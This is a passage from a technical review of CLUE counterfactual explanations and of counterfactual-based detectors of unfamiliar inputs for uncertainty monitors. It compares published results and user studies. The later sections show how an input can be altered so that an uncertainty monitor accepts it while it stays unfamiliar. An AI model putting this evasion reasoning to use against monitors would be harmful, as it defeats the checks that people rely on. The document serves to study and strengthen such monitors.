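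When relevance is measured as distance, CLUE wins four of the ten comparisons, ties one and loses five. With density, it wins six, ties one and loses three. According to the paper's text, CLUE performs best in eight of the ten, which doesn't match the paper's own table. On the epistemic part of COMPAS, no method does better than leaving the input unchanged.

CLUE's clearest advantage is on MNIST, which has by far the most features. U-FIDO performs best in both LSAT comparisons under either measure, probably because it can leave features unchanged, which helps when there are only four. For aleatoric uncertainty on the wine data, even the plain gradient step beats CLUE. The simpler methods are therefore also worth trying when auditing a small tabular model.

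The artificial data come from a kind of VAE, so they might favor methods that use one. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO would benefit as much as CLUE. That's a fair defense of the comparison between those two, but it doesn't cover local sensitivity, which uses no generative model.

They also ran a version on real data, using the network's own entropy and the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest training example. CLUE had the best average ratio of entropy removed to distance on every data set except wine, where U-FIDO was slightly ahead. On the credit data, however, the gradient step removed more entropy than CLUE on average (0.224 against 0.147) and ended closer to the training data (0.770 against 1.025), so that result is less clear than the ratio suggests. Without a known source, this version can't show whether any of the removed uncertainty was real.

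### A later test with planted noise

In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), Iversen, Witzke and colleagues tested CLUE on data with a simpler known source of uncertainty. Only five of the 75 features controlled how noisy the target was, so a good explanation should point to those five. They ranked the features by how much CLUE changed them on average over 200 inputs, then checked how many of the five were at the top.

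CLUE found 85% of the noise features for the 200 most uncertain inputs, 5% for 200 random inputs, and 2% for the 200 least uncertain ones. Guessing would find about 7%. The best alternative found all five noise features in each group. It adds an output for the noise level to an ordinary network, then applies a standard feature-importance method to that output.

The failure on confident inputs matters little for a monitor, which would explain only flagged inputs. A more serious problem is that CLUE changed almost every feature. Even for the most uncertain inputs, the five noise features received only 8% of the total change, barely more than if CLUE had changed all 75 features equally. Part of this is probably due to the reconstruction gap, because most of the features were independent random numbers, which a short code can't store. An auditor can reduce the problem by averaging explanations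 over many flagged inputs, or by looking only at the latent move.

### Whether people can use the explanations

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. Each question in their survey showed an input the network was uncertain about, a similar or contrasting input it was certain about, and a new test input. Participants had to say whether the network would be certain about the test input.

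The four variants of the survey differed only in whether the certain example was a CLUE counterfactual, a real example that a person had matched to the uncertain one, a random real example, or the result of a gradient step. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each variant and answered 18 questions, half about LSAT and half about COMPAS.

| Source of the certain example | All test inputs | Certain test inputs | Uncertain test inputs |
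|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE beat random examples only on the test inputs that the network was certain about. The percentages fit a survey with ten certain and eight uncertain test inputs. If so, students who saw random examples answered "uncertain" to about 149 of their 180 questions, which explains their perfect score on uncertain inputs. The design encouraged that answer because a pilot participant had paired each test input with a similar uncertain example, so every test input looked something like an input the network was unsure about.

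This suggests that CLUE could help a monitor's reviewers understand when the model's uncertainty will go away. It doesn't show that CLUE helps them notice uncertain inputs, since the students already recognized nearly all of these without it. The differences between CLUE and the other variants were highly statistically significant, but Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may have violated their test's assumption of independence. Each variant was also tested on only ten people, so a replication would be valuable.

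#### Later user studies

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study with 180 crowd workers. The workers saw three people's details and chose the person they thought the model would be most confident about. The model predicted income in one task and whether employees would leave their company in the other. In each task, 30 workers saw a table of counterfactual examples, 30 saw a graph of how the model's confidence changed with a feature, and 30 saw no explanation.

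Both kinds of explanation improved understanding and trust in both tasks. This supports the general idea behind CLUE but isn't a replication, because the study used a simple logistic regression model and required the counterfactuals to keep the predicted class, which CLUE's usually don't. The control group received no information about confidence, so the study shows that the explanations were better than no such information, but not that they were better than a random confident example.

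The workers' comments show that many looked for the closest example in the table instead of working out the trend. One had to choose between daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and picked 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example, although the model was more confident at lower rates. Workers who saw graphs were often unwilling to extend a trend beyond the range shown. A reviewer who sees a single CLUE counterfactual could easily look for the closest match to it instead of working out the trend, which is another reason to show several.

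Counterfactuals that give a range of values may also help users. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, a 2026 study in which people estimated house prices with a model's help, reports that users benefit from them.

The counterfactual with the smallest distance may also not be the one people find most relevant. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd workers in which the preferred counterfactual matched the one favored by distance in only 63.81% of cases. Those counterfactuals explained predictions and suggested actions, so the effort of acting on them probably mattered more than it would to someone reviewing an alarm. Still, a small distance is weak evidence that a person will find an explanation relevant.

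### Why these tests don't measure detection

The known-source test takes its inputs from the same source as the training data, and the main survey used ordinary test data. Neither included inputs from a different distribution, so a method could score perfectly on both and still turn every unfamiliar input into a convincing familiar one.

The known-source measures don't apply to some unfamiliar inputs. The source in the running example never produces a second feature of 3, so it has no true label probabilities for (0.5, 3). Without them, the input has no true entropy from which to subtract the counterfactual's entropy. A neural network acting as the source would still output probabilities for that input, but nothing in its training would make them correct.

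A small MNIST study by Antorán and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations, called CLUEs, help people predict when a network will be uncertain. They kept only fours, sevens and nines, and removed from the training set 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or looked similar to those that did. They did the same for fours with a closed top. The test set still contained both styles, and the network had high epistemic uncertainty about them. Five graduate students who saw labeled examples predicted the network's certainty correctly 67% of the time, and five others who also saw CLUEs were right 88% of the time.

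This shows that CLUE can help people recognize gaps in the training data when the model is uncertain about inputs that fall in them. But the students predicted whether the network would be certain, not whether the training set had contained that kind of digit. If the network had classified a crossed seven confidently, the seven would have counted as a certain input, even though a monitor should catch it.

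### Reliability under distribution shift

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed checking inputs and counterfactuals with a trust score:

trust = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A high trust score means that the input is much closer to training examples of the predicted class than to those of any other class. Delaney and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the trust scores were significantly lower than for digits. The network's ordinary confidence was a poor guide to whether an input was unfamiliar, as it often gave a probability of about 99% that a picture of a shirt was an eight.

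They then used the score to compare counterfactuals for misclassified digits. A method that made tiny changes to pixels produced counterfactuals with almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals, which suggests they were close to adversarial examples. A method guided by an autoencoder produced blurry images with an average trust score of 0.977, so they were about as close to another class as to the intended one. Retrieving the nearest training example from another class worked surprisingly well, though it changed the input more. A retrieved example is bound to look well grounded in the training data because it is part of that data.

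If we treat each class in the running example as a single point at its center, CLUE's counterfactual (1.75, 0) is 0.25 from the right-hand center and 3.75 from the left-hand one, so its trust score is 15. The gradient step's result, (3.33, 1.99), scores only 2.4. The score correctly ranks CLUE's counterfactual higher, but it works badly as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The unfamiliar input (4, 3) scores 1.9, so it looks safer than the ambiguous but familiar input (0, 0), which scores 1. The ratio doesn't measure how far an input is from all the training data, so it can confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity, as entropy does.

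Delaney and colleagues tested trust scores on images of unfamiliar clothing and on counterfactuals for familiar digits, but not on counterfactuals for the clothing. Their results support using trust scores to check finished explanations, but provide little evidence about whether an explanation of an unfamiliar input can be reliable.

#### When uncertainty predicts a stable explanation

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* found a link between aleatoric uncertainty and stable counterfactuals, but the link is narrow and depends on how the uncertainty is measured. In its experiments, a counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label, and it counts as stable if it is close to the original input. With a measure based on neighboring examples, the rank correlations between aleatoric uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. With the entropy-based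 measure, the kind CLUE can use, they ranged from −0.69 to 0.30 and were positive on two data sets. A monitor that splits entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts therefore can't rely on the aleatoric part to identify stable explanations.

Feature-importance explanations mostly showed the reverse pattern, changing more between neighboring inputs when aleatoric uncertainty was high. The paper therefore recommends counterfactuals for ambiguous inputs, feature importance for clear ones, and no explanation of the prediction when epistemic uncertainty is high. In the running example, the prediction for (4, 3) would be explained, but the prediction for (0.5, 3) would not.

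An explanation can also be perfectly repeatable and still point to the wrong feature. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, made individual features unfamiliar on purpose and checked whether they rose in the ranking of features that contribute to the uncertainty. They didn't test CLUE, but methods that assign each feature a share of the uncertainty. The score is

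(old rank − new rank) / old rank

so a feature that moves from tenth place to third scores 0.7. On wine data, they moved each feature to four standard deviations above its mean. Gradient-based methods scored about 0.7, while two methods that work by perturbing inputs scored −0.5 and −2.0, so the altered feature actually fell in the ranking. On MNIST, where they inverted small patches of the image, every method had a negative score. Yet the MNIST explanations ranked the pixels almost identically from one run to the next.

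Schiller and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Brown and Talbert that would suit CLUE well. The test uses artificial data with two features, each restricted to a strict range. It counts how often the explanation gives the highest score to a feature that is outside its range. This checks whether an explanation identifies what is unfamiliar about an input already known to be unfamiliar. It doesn't check detection, which requires telling unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

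### An experiment that would test detection

A direct test needs familiar and unfamiliar inputs about which the model is equally uncertain. Otherwise, a detector could succeed just by using the entropy, and the explanation would get the credit. In the running example, (0.5, 3) could be paired with the familiar input (0.1, 0), since both have an entropy of 0.688 nats. The experiment could go as follows:

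1. Train the classifier and the VAE on familiar data only. Choose CLUE's settings and all thresholds using one collection of unfamiliar inputs, and keep several other kinds for the test.
2. Match each unfamiliar test input with a familiar one of nearly equal entropy. Include pairs below the monitor's threshold, so that the test covers unfamiliar inputs on which the model is confident.
3. Generate counterfactuals for both inputs in every pair without using their true status. Record the reconstruction gap, the latent move and the final entropy.
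4. Measure how often these numbers rank the unfamiliar input of a pair as more suspicious. Entropy alone should be right about half the time. Test the reconstruction gap by itself too, because it doesn't require a counterfactual search.
5. Show single inputs to reviewers and ask whether each belongs to the kind of data that the model was trained on. Some reviewers see only the input and its uncertainty, some also see a random confident example, and some see the rebuilt input and the counterfactual.
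6. Count unfamiliar inputs that reviewers accept separately from familiar ones that they reject, and analyze the results by reviewer, since one person's answers are related.

The search would be worth including in a detector only if it improved on the reconstruction gap in step 4. Even if it didn't, an explanation could still help reviewers, provided that seeing it led them to accept fewer unfamiliar inputs without rejecting many more familiar ones. But if the counterfactuals look convincing, reviewers might accept more unfamiliar inputs instead.

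## Turning counterfactuals into a detector

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on CLUE, but researchers have combined counterfactuals with detection in other ways. Some generate a counterfactual to explain why a separate detector flagged an input. Stoica and colleagues instead use the distance to a counterfactual to flag the input. Explaining flagged inputs well is not evidence that counterfactuals can detect unfamiliar ones, because the explanations don't help with unfamiliar inputs that the detector missed.

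### Explaining an alarm

CLUE explains why a classifier is unsure about an input, which is not quite the same as explaining why the input is unfamiliar. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) addresses unfamiliarity directly. It changes an unfamiliar input so that it resembles the training data, and calls the result an OOD counterfactual. The first step changes features that help tell the classes apart (class-relevant), and the other changes features that don't (class-irrelevant), such as the background of a photograph.

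The paper's example is a shape classifier trained only on red triangles and blue circles that now receives a purple hexagon. Changing the color gives a blue hexagon, which is closer to the training data but still has an unknown shape. Changing the shape then gives a blue circle. The example isn't ideal, because color predicts shape perfectly in that training set, so the paper's method would count color as class-relevant.

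To sort the features, Keshtmand and colleagues first apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They then look for the group A of these components that minimizes

H(y | A) − H(y | rest)

Here H(y | A) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the components in A are known. The difference is low when A nearly determines the class and the remaining components hardly help. Adding components to A tends to lower the difference slightly, so the method uses the smaller group when the improvement is small. Finally, the method fits a mixture of bell curves to each group and changes the input until its class-irrelevant components are likely under their mixture, then does the same for the class-relevant ones. These two changes can also be made in the reverse order.

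In the running example, only feature 1 is class-relevant. If feature 2 varied slightly around 0, so that a bell curve would fit it, the method would take (0.5, 3) to (0.5, 0) and then to about (2, 0). These steps closely match the reconstruction gap and the latent move in CLUE. But the method doesn't use the classifier's entropy, so it could explain an alarm about (4, 3) just as well if another detector raised one.

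Keshtmand and colleagues compared their two-step method with three general-purpose counterfactual methods on five tabular data sets. They measured realism by how well a detector could separate the counterfactuals from familiar data, so a lower AUROC was better. The table compares the two-step method's AUROC with the lowest among the other three.

| Data set | AUROC, two-step | AUROC, lowest of the others | Distance, two-step | Distance, lowest of the others |
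|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.860 | 0.994 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.052 | 0.364 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Heart | 0.382 | 0.384 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Thyroid | 0.312 | 0.686 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Cardio | 0.918 | 0.898 | 10.9 | 21.1 |

The realism results are weaker than they look. A counterfactual indistinguishable from real data would have an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. On the diabetes data, 0.052 means the counterfactual looked more typical than a real record in about 95% of pairs. If 0.5 is the target, the two-step method is clearly better only on the wine data. The distance results are more convincing, since the method stayed closer to the original on four of the five data sets without any term that rewards closeness. Splitting the features seems to be the reason, because the average distance on the thyroid data rose from 3.6 to 10.6 when a single mixture was used for all of them.

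The method has to try many combinations of features, and principal component analysis can only find linear patterns, so for now the method suits small tabular data.

#### Several explanations for a flagged image

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to turn a flagged image into several versions that the detector scores as normal. A second network pushes the results to look real, and a third has to tell the versions apart, which keeps them from all being the same.

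In one experiment, an image was normal if it showed a red digit or a 1 of any color. One counterfactual can make a green 7 normal by removing its horizontal bar, which leaves a green 1, and another can do so by turning the 7 red. A heatmap of the same kind of anomaly highlighted only the bar, so a reviewer would not have learned that the color mattered.

The detector usually scored the generated images as normal. On CIFAR-10, its scores barely separated them from real normal images, with AUROCs between 44% and 55%. On MNIST, the AUROCs were between 72% and 82%, so many of the counterfactuals still looked anomalous. Images that pass the detector can also be poor substitutes for real ones. When Liznerski and colleagues retrained a detector on counterfactuals instead of the normal CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 59%, compared with 96% for the detector trained on real images. On MNIST, the AUROC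 fell only from 98% to 91%.

The explanations may be most useful for finding faults in the detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained one detector with only blue digits as examples of anomalies, and its AUROC was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained with a broad collection of colored letters. The counterfactuals for a blue 0 looked roughly right, but those for a cyan 5 and a yellow 8 didn't look like normal images. An auditor who saw them would have good reason to suspect that the detector had learned to detect blue. A badly trained generator could produce equally strange images, though, so the auditor would still have to test the detector on other colors.

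### Raising an alarm

Stoica and colleagues start from the idea that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. For each class y other than the predicted one, their detector finds a counterfactual c_y, an input that the network assigns to y. It averages the distances to these counterfactuals and divides by the distance from the input to the training mean μ:

S(x) = (1 / (C − 1)) Σ_y ‖c_y − x‖ / ‖x − μ‖

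C is the number of classes, and the detector flags x when S(x) is below the threshold.

Because searching for counterfactuals among raw pixels is slow, Stoica and colleagues replace x with the output of the network's penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. The counterfactuals and the mean are then points in the same space. Using this output also separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than using raw pixels.

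The counterfactuals come from one of two methods, NNCE or NICE. NNCE takes the nearest training example that the network assigns to class y. NICE also finds such an example but copies only some of its features into the input, so its counterfactuals are usually closer to the original input. Neither method needs a generative model, and the detector doesn't use an uncertainty score.

#### What the normalization does

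The model in the running example has no hidden layers, so its two features can stand in for the penultimate layer. The averaged model changes its label where feature 1 is 0, and the training mean is (0, 0). Suppose the left-hand training example closest to the boundary is (−1, 0). The table gives the score calculated with the exact distance to the boundary and with the distance to this nearest neighbor.

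| Input | Distance to boundary | Distance to neighbor | Distance to mean | Boundary score | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| (0.5, 3), unfamiliar | 0.5 | 3.35 | 3.04 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| (4, 3), unfamiliar | 4 | 5.83 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| (10, 0), unfamiliar | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1.10 |

Without the division, the distance to the boundary makes (4, 3) and (10, 0) look safer than the familiar input. The distance to the neighbor makes all three unfamiliar inputs look safer, because it is larger for them than for the familiar one. Dividing by the distance to the mean fixes this. The neighbor score then ranks all three as more suspicious than the familiar input, including (10, 0), which both entropy and the reconstruction gap miss. Far from the data, an input is almost equally distant from the neighbor and the mean, so the ratio approaches 1.

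In this example, the normalization contributes at least as much as the counterfactual. A real network may behave differently. On CIFAR-10, the average NNCE score was 0.32 for familiar images and 0.19 for house numbers. Both are well below 1, so the counterfactuals were much closer to the inputs than the mean was, unlike in the table.

### How well it detects unfamiliar images

Stoica and colleagues tested the detector on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The next table gives averages over four unfamiliar data sets, in percent, for their detector and four of its eight competitors. KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples, ViM combines features with logits, and fDBD uses a formula to approximate the distance to the boundaries.

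| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-200 AUROC | ImageNet-200 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distance, NICE | 93.5 | 25.8 | 95.3 | 22.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 91.3 | 29.5 | 97.1 | 13.8 | 92.6 | 33.6 |
| fDBD | 93.2 | 23.8 | 82.0 | 51.4 | 90.2 | 35.0 |
| KNN | 93.1 | 24.1 | 82.9 | 53.3 | 89.1 | 39.0 |
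| ViM | 93.4 | 25.7 | 81.7 | 50.5 | 87.1 | 38.1 |
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 31.5 | 79.3 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 45.3 |

(For KNN on CIFAR-10, the paper prints an average AUROC of 89.24%, but its four results average 93.07%.)

On CIFAR-10, the detector is on average about as good as its best competitors, but its results vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar image. With NICE, only 5.7% of house numbers passed as familiar, compared with 48.6% of the images in Places365, a collection of photographs of places. With NNCE, 60.6% of the Places365 images passed. Both versions did worse on Places365 than fDBD (29.2%) and even plain softmax confidence (42.5%), so the detector would have been a poor choice for a system that might encounter unfamiliar scenery.

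The CIFAR-100 results are far better. NNCE let through only 0.04% of house numbers, while the best competitor let through 46.4%. Places365 was again the hardest data set, but NNCE let through 35.5% of it, far less than any competitor. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring distances to more boundaries makes the score more accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes and NNCE's lead there is small.

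The lower average FPR95 on ImageNet-200 also depends on a single data set, OpenImage-O, where only 1.55% of the images passed as familiar, compared with 27.2% for fDBD. On the other three data sets, the average FPR95 was 44.2%, worse than fDBD's 37.6%, although the average AUROC was still slightly higher. On SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen to be difficult, 73.6% of the images passed. Because the results are near-perfect on a few data sets and ordinary on the rest, an independent replication is needed.

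Of the two search methods, NICE did better on CIFAR-10 and NNCE on CIFAR-100, so a designer would have to try both on validation data.

#### Runtime and explanations

With 100 classes, the NNCE version took 8.74 milliseconds per image on a 28-core CPU. Searching only the 50 most probable classes cut this to 4.53 milliseconds and raised FPR95 from 13.8% to 14.1%. Searching only 25 took 2.24 milliseconds and raised FPR95 to 14.9%, still much lower than any competitor's. The reported time for fDBD is 0.53 milliseconds, but that was on a GPU with only ten classes, so the real difference in speed is unclear.

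The detector can explain its alarms by showing the training images it has already found. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The reviewer would see the most similar examples of 3s and of other digits, and could notice that the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s but didn't really match either. In another case, an oddly written 5 that the network had classified as a 0 clearly resembled the 5s. Both cases were hand-picked, and nobody has tested the explanations on users. However, the images are real, so no decoder can erase what was unusual about the input.

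### Why this doesn't validate CLUE

The detector measures how far an input is from a change of class, and unfamiliar inputs should have smaller distances. A CLUE-based score would instead measure how far an input is from a confident, realistic version of itself. Unfamiliar inputs should then have larger distances, because more about them has to change. So although both methods measure the distance to a counterfactual, these results don't show that CLUE can detect unfamiliar inputs.

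In the running example, the unfamiliar input (0.5, 3) and the familiar but ambiguous input (0.5, 0) are both 0.5 away from a change of class. With the settings used earlier, the distance to the CLUE counterfactual is 4.25 for the unfamiliar input and 1.25 for the familiar one. Applying the rule "flag small distances" to CLUE would therefore flag the familiar input first.

In their experiments, Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE to roughly the 20% most uncertain points in each ordinary test set. They did not measure whether any number from the search could be used to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

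### Scores that CLUE could supply

CLUE produces at least three numbers that could serve as detection scores: the reconstruction gap, the latent move, and the uncertainty left in the final counterfactual. This table lists them for five inputs, again with λ_x = 0.2.

| Input | Original entropy | Reconstruction gap | Latent move | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
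| (0.5, 0), familiar but ambiguous | 0.582 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.132 |
| (0.5, 3), unfamiliar | 0.688 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.132 |
| (4, 3), unfamiliar | 0.022 | 3 | 0 | 0.003 |
| (10, 0), unfamiliar | 0.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

#### Reconstruction gap

The gap catches inputs with features that the decoder can't produce, even if the classifier is confident. It is the only one of the three that catches (4, 3), and the only one that researchers have tested widely, though they tested it as a score for autoencoders in general and not as part of CLUE.

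*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compares several scores for sorting an inspection robot's runs into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. Reconstruction error was one of the two worst. The error in predicting the model's latent codes worked much better and classified about 91% of the runs correctly.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* gives an extreme example of an anomaly with a small gap. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had an error of only 0.014 when it rebuilt an artificial image that looked like none of them. The lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. Such blind spots depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. They sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next, so an auditor who finds none should repeat the check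 after every retraining.

#### Latent move

A large latent move means the rebuilt input is far from anything the classifier is confident about. This could catch an unfamiliar input whose code falls between the classes. For example, *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and found that images from CIFAR-100 landed mainly between the centers of the familiar classes.

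However, ambiguous familiar inputs land there too, so the latent move alone would mostly measure ambiguity. The size of the move also depends on the search settings. For example, δ-CLUE, from Ley and colleagues, limits it to at most δ.

Nobody seems to have tested CLUE's latent move as a detection score. The closest relative with published results is likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, developed for VAEs. It retrains the encoder on the single input in question and measures how much the VAE's likelihood improves:

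regret(x) = L(x; encoder tuned to x) − L(x; original encoder)

L is the VAE's estimate of the log-likelihood. The original encoder should already handle a familiar input well, so optimization should improve L little, while an unfamiliar input leaves more room for improvement. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the optimization can start from the encoder's output, as CLUE's does. Xiao and colleagues report that the method had the best overall results of those they tried on VAEs.

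This is encouraging for the idea of scoring each input by running a search on it. But likelihood regret searches for a better description of the same input, while CLUE searches for a different input with lower uncertainty. Running CLUE's search with only the distance term would resemble likelihood regret more closely than using the latent move does.

#### Uncertainty left after the search

If the search ends with high entropy, it has found no confident and realistic version of the input nearby. High final entropy might therefore flag unfamiliar inputs that resemble none of the classes. This approach also seems to be untested, and there are reasons to expect little from it. In the table, final entropy is lowest for (4, 3) and (10, 0), so it ranks them as safer than the typical training example.

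High remaining uncertainty can have other causes, such as a bad starting point or a large λ_x. A more robust version would run δ-CLUE from many starting points and record the share of searches that end below the entropy threshold. A low share would be harder to attribute to unlucky starting points, but it would depend on δ.

#### Combining the scores

None of the three catches (10, 0), but the encoder gives it a code of 10, far from the codes of familiar inputs, which cluster around −2 and 2.

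Orglmeister and colleagues build their detector on this combination. A familiar input should have a code in the region that familiar inputs use *and* a small reconstruction error, and an unfamiliar input should fail at least one of these conditions. In the running example, (10, 0) fails the condition on the code, and (0.5, 3) and (4, 3) fail the one on the error. To put the two scores on the same scale, they use a low and a high percentile of each score s on familiar validation data:

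s̃ = (s − s_low) / (s_high − s_low)

The distance score compares the distances from the code to the centers of the classes. The reconstruction error uses a trained network to measure how similar the input and its reconstruction look, which worked better than comparing pixels directly. The detector takes the larger of the two scaled scores, so one high score is enough to flag the input.

On MNIST, the combined score had an AUROC of 99.9% for near-OOD images and 100% for far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the figures were 80.0% and 90.6%, compared with 90.6% and 93.2% for a deep ensemble. With CIFAR-100, they were only 65.3% and 74.2%. This is partly because the method also uses the VAE's latent space to classify images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 48.8%. CLUE uses a separate classifier, so its VAE wouldn't lower classification accuracy, but a VAE for varied photographs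 would be just as hard to train.

Orglmeister and colleagues also tested the approach on images from a camera mounted on a commuter train. The familiar classes were people and trains, and the unfamiliar images were false detections that showed neither. The AUROC was 87.9%, or 88.8% with a different distance score, probably because the camera angle, lighting and weather varied little. The VAE often rebuilt background images as something that looked like a person. This is worrying for a monitor that shows reviewers a realistic counterfactual, because they might see a convincing person where there was none.

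Anyone who already has CLUE's VAE should record the reconstruction gap and the distance to the nearest familiar codes for every input. Both need only one pass through the VAE, whereas a CLUE search took several seconds per digit on a CPU. The latent move and the remaining uncertainty are worth computing for flagged inputs, where the search has to run anyway to produce the explanation. They shouldn't affect the decision to raise an alarm until someone has shown that they improve on the faster scores.

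## How a confidence-raising change can hide an unfamiliar input

CLUE looks for low uncertainty close to the original input, and low uncertainty is what an uncertainty monitor accepts. A successful counterfactual therefore passes the monitor by construction. Suppose that the monitor flagged an unfamiliar input and that a changed version x′ now passes. There are two possibilities:

explanation: U(x′) ≤ τ, and x′ is familiar

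evasion: U(x′) ≤ τ, and x′ is still unfamiliar

CLUE's objective includes the uncertainty U but no term for familiarity. Whether x′ is familiar therefore depends on which inputs the search can reach, and in CLUE the decoder determines this.

Showing a reviewer the changed input x′ beside the flagged original is safe, because the reviewer already knows that the model was uncertain about the original. Problems can arise when x′ replaces the original, though some replacements are harmless. For example, if someone retakes a blurred photograph, the model may become confident because the new image is clearer.

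A familiar x′ can still mislead if the data have changed but the object they describe has not. Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes changes at the level of the model from changes in the real world. In one of its examples, a loan applicant lists two more pets than she has, and the bank's model approves the loan although nothing about her has changed. Similarly, overwriting an unfamiliar measurement with an ordinary value produces a familiar record of an unfamiliar object, and a monitor that checks only the record can't detect this. The change is therefore harmless only if the new input is both familiar and true.

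### The input (2, 3)

In the running example, the monitor flags the input (0.5, 3). Suppose feature 1 is raised to 2 and feature 2 stays at 3. With weights (2, 1), the sum is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, which gives a probability of 0.999. With weights (2, −1), the sum is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, which gives 0.731. The average probability is 0.865, and its entropy is 0.396 nats. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor accepts the changed input.

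Feature 2 is still 3, a value no training example had. The VAE rebuilds (2, 3) as (2, 0), so the reconstruction gap is 3, the same as before the change. The two models' logits also remain 6 apart. Epistemic uncertainty nevertheless falls from 0.460 to 0.101 nats, because both models now predict the same class and differ only in confidence.

The next table compares (2, 3) with other inputs. The total is CLUE's objective with λ_x = 0.2, so lower is better.

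| Input | Entropy | Distance from (0.5, 3) | Total | Monitor | Reconstruction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3), original | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 | flags | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 0.396 | 1.5 | 0.696 | accepts | 3 |
| (2.9, 3) | 0.130 | 2.4 | 0.610 | accepts | 3 |
| (0.5, 0), rebuilt | 0.582 | 3 | 1.182 | flags | 0 |
| (1.75, 0), CLUE's counterfactual | 0.132 | 4.25 | 0.982 | accepts | 0 |

By CLUE's own objective, (2, 3) is much better than (1.75, 0), the counterfactual that CLUE returns, and (2.9, 3) is better still. Setting feature 2 to 0 adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the total, so the distance term penalizes removing what makes the input unfamiliar. CLUE returns (1.75, 0) only because its decoder can only produce points where feature 2 is 0.

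The problem is worse if the method must return the closest input that gets a different output, which is how Freiesleben defines a counterfactual. If the output is the monitor's decision, the closest accepted input is about (1.71, 3), only 1.21 away from the original. A method that followed this definition exactly, with no decoder, would return an evasion every time it explained this alarm.

The manifold constraint therefore protects the explanation by limiting which candidates CLUE can show a reviewer, but it doesn't protect the monitor. The monitor relies only on uncertainty, and people can change an input without using the decoder.

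This can happen without bad intentions. CLUE's explanation for (0.5, 3) amounts to "raise feature 1 by 1.25 and set feature 2 to 0". Suppose someone treats this as advice but can change only feature 1. The input becomes (1.75, 3), with an entropy of 0.486. That is just below the threshold, so the input is no longer flagged, even though feature 2, which made it unfamiliar, is still 3.

Some stricter requirements for counterfactuals would help only if someone chose their settings well. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* requires connectedness, which means that a counterfactual lies close to a known example of its class and a path between them crosses no decision boundary. The straight line from (2, 3) to the training example (2, 0) crosses no boundary, so whether (2, 3) fails the test depends on whether the tester counts a distance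 of 3 as close.

### Are these changes adversarial examples?

Ley and colleagues write that CLUE's changes "are distinct from adversarial examples", which they describe as nearby points that change the label. Their results fit this only partly, since 13% of the CLUE counterfactuals for uncertain 4s changed label.

That figure doesn't show whether the changes were legitimate explanations. A 4 whose label changed may really have turned into a 9, which is legitimate when the objective has no preferred class. The other 87% kept their label but may still not be legitimate, because a change can get an input past the monitor without affecting its class. For example, the model predicts the right-hand class at both (0.5, 3) and (2, 3). The 4s were also familiar inputs, so these percentages are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Antorán and colleagues had already used a more fitting term in their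 2020 paper, where they describe the noisy, confidently classified digit from the plain gradient step as one of the "adversarial examples for uncertainty".

#### The same problem with two names

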